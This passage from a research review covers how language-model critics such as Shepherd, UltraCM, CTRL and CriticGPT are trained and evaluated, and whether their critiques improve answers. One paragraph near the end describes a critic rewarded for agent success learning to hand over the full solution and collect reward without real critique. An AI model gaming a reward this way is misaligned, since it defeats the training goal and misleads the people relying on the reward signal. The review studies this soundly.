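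For the test, Sun and colleagues took 100 questions and answers from Shepherd's human-annotated data, each with its annotator's critique, and added two critiques from other models to each. Two postgraduate students judged the statements in place of GPT-4, and a third checked their work. The F1 scores from these human labels served as the gold standard. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with the gold scores, and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows how often each method agreed with the gold scores on which of two model-written critiques was better.

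| Method | Correlation, human critiques | Correlation, model critiques | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rating from 1 to 7 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 33% |
| GPT-4 pairwise comparison | – | – | 55% |
| MetaCritique F1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 77% |

The 33% is probably so low because two critiques often receive the same whole-number rating, which leaves no winner. Pairwise comparison does better, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but its 55% is barely above chance.

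These numbers exaggerate MetaCritique's advantage. The students worked with GPT-4's statements and reference critiques, and the gold scores used MetaCritique's own formula, so the gold standard shared most of MetaCritique's steps and would naturally agree with it. Some of the disagreement also reflects different ideas of a good critique, since a short critique that identifies the one important error could deserve a 7 from GPT-4 and still have low recall. Unlike Shepherd's, the pairwise instructions asked for an explanation first and warned against favouring longer critiques.

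A second experiment avoids most of this circularity. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise answers using each of two critiques, and people compared the revisions. The critique that GPT-4 had preferred in pairwise comparison led to the better revision 29% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time. The figures for MetaCritique's preferred critique were 51% and 27%. When GPT-4 compared the revisions, it favoured those from its preferred critiques by 44% to 33%. This casts more doubt on the Shepherd results than the correlations do, because it suggests that GPT-4 can prefer the less useful critique and then approve of the revision based on it.

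GPT-4 was much better at narrow questions. It was 88–89% accurate at judging whether a single statement was true, about the same as a student who had not worked on the labels. Part of its weakness seems to be in combining many details into one judgment.

Sun and colleagues also used MetaCritique, with GPT-4 as the judge, to score the annotators' critiques from Shepherd's data. These had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%, compared with 81% and 64% for GPT-3.5 and 70% and 51% for the 13B SelFee. The annotators' critiques contained about three statements each, compared with eight for the models'. The annotators had been instructed to skip minor problems, so lower recall is not necessarily a fault. Shepherd does not appear in the ranking, presumably because its weights were not available.

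All of this concerns GPT-4, whose June 2023 version gave Shepherd its scores. Much stronger models now exist and may well judge critiques better, but that does not make the 2023 scores more reliable.

### Whether the critiques improve answers

Wang and colleagues present Shepherd as a way to improve other models' answers, but they never used its critiques to revise an answer. A high rating for a critique is an imperfect substitute for checking whether it improves the answer, as the frog example shows.

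The experiment would have been fairly simple. One model could have revised the same answers once with Shepherd's critiques, once with ChatGPT's and once with none. For the multiple-choice datasets, the team could then have counted correct answers before and after revision, without GPT-4 or human raters. They could also have used the answer keys to measure how often each critic rejected a correct answer or accepted a wrong one. Others cannot easily run these tests, because Wang and colleagues mention no test items, model critiques or ratings in their repository description.

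## What later work did with Shepherd's data and idea

Cui and colleagues did not have access to Shepherd's weights, so they instead tested a model that someone outside Meta had trained on Shepherd's data. It scored far below every other critic in their comparison.

### A test of the released critiques

The Hugging Face user reciprocate (2023) uploaded the substitute, *shepherd-13b*, on 24 August 2023, about two weeks after the Shepherd paper came out. Cui and colleagues compared it with several other models, including their own critic, UltraCM. They took five datasets from Shepherd's evaluation, added four on maths and coding, and sampled 50 questions from each. GPT-4 rated the critiques from 1 to 7, using a prompt adapted from the Shepherd paper.

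| Critic | GPT-4's average in the Shepherd paper | GPT-4's average in Cui and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.25 | 6.17 |
| UltraCM (13B) | – | 5.92 |
| SelFee | 5.49 (7B) | 5.41 (13B) |
| Shepherd | 5.37 (Meta's 7B model) | 3.23 (community 13B model) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and SelFee scored almost the same in both tests, so Shepherd's two-point drop probably comes from differences between the two Shepherd models rather than from a stricter test.

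The community model started from StableBeluga-13B, a chat model that should have been a better base than LLaMA-7B. But it was apparently trained on only the released human-annotated critiques, which were about a sixth of Shepherd's data.

In one sample, the community model critiques an answer to a problem about a shop that had 100 customers on the first day, 50 more than that on the second, and 500 in total by the third. The answer gives 150 for the first day, 200 for the second, and 350 in total. The model correctly flags that the answer leaves out the third day's customers, but it misses the mistake about the first day.

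The judging may have exaggerated the gap. GPT-4 rated the critiques one at a time, which Wang and colleagues had advised against. It may also have favoured UltraCM's style, because UltraCM had learned from critiques by GPT-4. All this makes the score of 3.23 weak evidence about Meta's model. It is somewhat better evidence that 1,317 human critiques were not enough on their own, though poor training or an unsuitable prompt could also explain the score.

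### From human critiques to AI feedback

Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They collected 255,864 answers from 17 models and had GPT-4 critique each one, telling it to act as a tutor and suggest improvements without giving the answer. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, has almost 200 times as many critiques as Shepherd's human-annotated data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on these critiques to make UltraCM.

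UltraCM came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo in its developers' own test, but less close in a more careful one in *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *CRITICEVAL* cites the Shepherd paper as evidence that GPT-4 is unreliable at rating critiques. To make the ratings more reliable, Lan, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference critique for each answer, which GPT-4 had drafted and people had corrected. These references raised the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.79 for an average human rater.

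On this benchmark's 10-point scale, the chat version of Llama 2 13B scored 3.70, UltraCM scored 4.12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.21. Training on GPT-4's critiques seems to have helped UltraCM, but not enough to match GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* compared datasets and found that using several models to write the critiques worked better. The researchers fine-tuned a critic on their own dataset, MultiCritique, then added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning improved the critic's score by a further 6.3 percentage points on the CriticEval benchmark, but by only 0.5 points on another benchmark, CriticBench. The paper cites Shepherd, though its method has little in common with Shepherd's use of forum data and paid annotators.

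Tianlu Wang and others at Meta also moved away from human annotation, but they trained judges, which decide how good an answer is. For Self-Taught Evaluators (2024), they trained a judge on pairs of model-written answers in which one was designed to be worse, so they needed no human preference labels. J1 (2025), also from Meta, used reinforcement learning to train judges to reason before giving a verdict. Both projects trained judges to give accurate verdicts rather than advice on improving an answer, so neither produced a critic in Shepherd's sense.

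### Rewarding critiques for better revisions

To find out whether models could act on critiques, Lan and colleagues tested how well they revised maths and coding answers with critiques from different sources. InternLM2-20B, an open model, produced a correct revision 7% of the time with critiques from Llama 2 70B, 10% with its own critiques and 50% with the reference critiques. But GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it drafted the reference critiques, so some of them may have given the answer away.

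Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, made successful revision the goal of training. They cite Shepherd as a critic that learned from human feedback, and their own method, CTRL, needs none. It works on programming problems that come with automatic tests:

1. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, writes a program.
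2. The critic, which starts from the same model, writes several critiques of the program.
3. The fixed model revises the program once for each critique.
4. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests, and 0 if it does not.

Training then compares the critiques of the same program. If critique $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the critique's advantage is

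$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If one of four critiques leads to a working program, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful critique has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have advantages of −0.58. Training then makes the successful critique more likely and the others less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and those critiques don't contribute to the critic's training.

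Before this stage, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on critiques that a model had written after seeing the test results. The table shows how each critic affected programs for CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
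| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained as a critic | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| CTRL, fine-tuning only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CTRL, with reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

The last row follows from the first, since $7.88 + 4.73 - 0.85 = 11.76$. With five rounds of critique and revision, the trained critic raised the total to 16.24%.

CTRL's result with fine-tuning alone is the most relevant to Shepherd. The fine-tuned critic broke almost as many programs as it fixed, and reinforcement learning prevented most of this breakage. Like Shepherd's annotators, the model that wrote CTRL's training critiques had information that the critic would not have later, but Shepherd might have behaved differently on everyday questions.

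CTRL's trained critic also helped a stronger model, raising GPT-4o's success rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with its own critiques (34.8%) than with CTRL's (33.4%).

Xie and colleagues chose a 32B critic partly because smaller ones had done badly in preliminary tests. A 7B critic without special training either made no difference or made the programs worse, even when it could see the test results. Judging by the percentages, each model probably solved only about ten problems to begin with, so this is weak evidence against small critics.

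Most questions to a chatbot have no automatic test. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used a judge model instead, but had it compare answers and not critiques. For a critique $c$ of an original answer $y_0$, they generated $M = 5$ revisions and calculated the reward as

$$\text{CU}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{PS}(y_j, y_0).$$

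PS is 1 if the judge prefers revision $y_j$ to the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. If three revisions win, one ties and one loses, the critique scores 0.7. The judge compared each pair in both orders, because models can favour an answer for its position.

The smallest critic had 7 billion parameters, like Shepherd. The original answers to GSM8K maths problems were right 42% of the time. Revisions were right 49% of the time with the untrained critic, 55% after training on critiques that the judge preferred, and 64% after training on the new reward.

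A human comparison on 200 answers, using a critic based on Llama 3 8B, shows more directly why the training target matters. People preferred this critic's critiques to those of Llama 3 70B by a net 50.5 percentage points, but to those of a version trained on preferred critiques by only 8.5 points. When people compared the revised answers, the critic led both rivals by about 20 points. People liked the critiques from the version trained on preferred critiques much more than the 70B model's, but the answers revised using them were hardly any better.

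This is a problem for Shepherd's results, which all measure how good its critiques looked to a judge. Yu and colleagues use a similar idea but do not discuss Shepherd, so their method is not a documented continuation of it.

Different tests of revised answers can rank critics differently. Of the five critics that Yu and colleagues started from, UltraCM led to the smallest share of revisions preferred by GPT-4 but the second-highest accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with known answers.

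### Self-correction and reasoning models

A separate critic is needed only if models can't reliably correct themselves. According to Xie and colleagues, a 2023 study by Jie Huang and colleagues found that self-correction without outside feedback can make answers worse. Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern on maths and coding, where models produced correct revisions 13.0% of the time with their own critiques and 14.4% with no critique. On tasks such as summarising and general chat, self-critique helped slightly.

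Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, tested self-correction on eight sets of maths and science questions. They count a critique as good if it leads to a correct answer, and list Shepherd's evaluation among the earlier ones that had GPT-4 compare critiques. They also found that, in an older benchmark that marks a critique by its verdict alone, about 32% of the critiques with the right verdict were of low quality. Shepherd's scale has a milder version of this problem, because any critique with the right verdict scores at least 4 out of 7.

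Five ordinary models, including GPT-4o, lost between 1.8 and 5.1 percentage points on average when they critiqued and corrected their own answers. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gained 3.3 points. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering.

That gain is less impressive than it looks because o1-mini improved from 20% to 44% on college maths, while the other models had scored at least 40% on their first attempt. Its first answers may have failed for a minor reason such as formatting. On the science questions in MMLU-STEM, self-critique lowered its accuracy by 28 points. These results suggest that reasoning models could correct some mistakes by early 2025, but not that they could reliably tell which answers to leave alone.

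More recent methods train this ability directly. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on critiques of solutions, much as Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned LLaMA, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reflection. The same model answers questions or critiques answers, depending on the prompt.

*ReCrit* (2026) addresses the risk that a model will abandon a correct answer when a critic objects. Its training favours useful corrections over giving in to bad criticism. It raised the average accuracy after criticism of Qwen3.5-4B, a model smaller than Shepherd, from 38% to 51%, while the other training methods compared reached at most 42%. The result suggests that critique sometimes fails because of how a model responds to it.

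Researchers are still training separate critics. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between training the critic and training the model it critiques. The reasoning is that a critique is only useful if that particular model can act on it, and what the model can do changes as it improves.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which carry out a task over many steps. The critic gives advice along the way, and its reward depends on whether the agent succeeds. A 4B critic raised a 4B agent's success rate by 25 percentage points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. It also helped larger models that were not used in its training.

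On tasks that a model can solve in one pass, a critic rewarded only for the agent's success can learn to write out the whole solution for the agent to copy. It then earns a high reward without any real critique. Shepherd's annotators were told not to copy the correct answer, but this reward has no such rule.

Papers such as *CriticGen* (2026) still cite Shepherd, but the newer methods are closer to CTRL than to Shepherd because they reward critiques for their effects.

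### Critics for human reviewers

Critiques can also help people judge answers, which was the purpose of Saunders and colleagues' work at OpenAI. In a later OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. CriticGPT resembles Shepherd, but they do not cite Shepherd and name Saunders and colleagues' model as its closest predecessor.

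CriticGPT is a GPT-4-family model trained on human ratings of critiques. Such ratings are unreliable when the rater does not know what is wrong with the answer, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug and then rate critiques of the altered code. The contractors could check whether a critique mentioned the bug they had inserted. Critics trained without altered code did much worse, which the team attributes to lower agreement between raters.

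CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent 50 minutes on each review, which made this a meaningful comparison, though the best programmers might still have beaten the model. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time.

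The disadvantage is that CriticGPT also invents bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted human rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlighted passages},$$

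where each highlighted passage comes with a comment on a possible problem. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The team did not know which setting would be best for people who review training data.

Human reviewers can remove some of the false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They still reported more imaginary bugs than contractors who worked without CriticGPT, so they missed some of the model's mistakes.

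McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. CriticGPT was clearly useful for finding answers that deserved another look, but reviewers did not confirm a serious problem in most of the answers it flagged, and some may have trusted it too much.

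The team did not test whether a model trained on these assisted reviews would write better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases.
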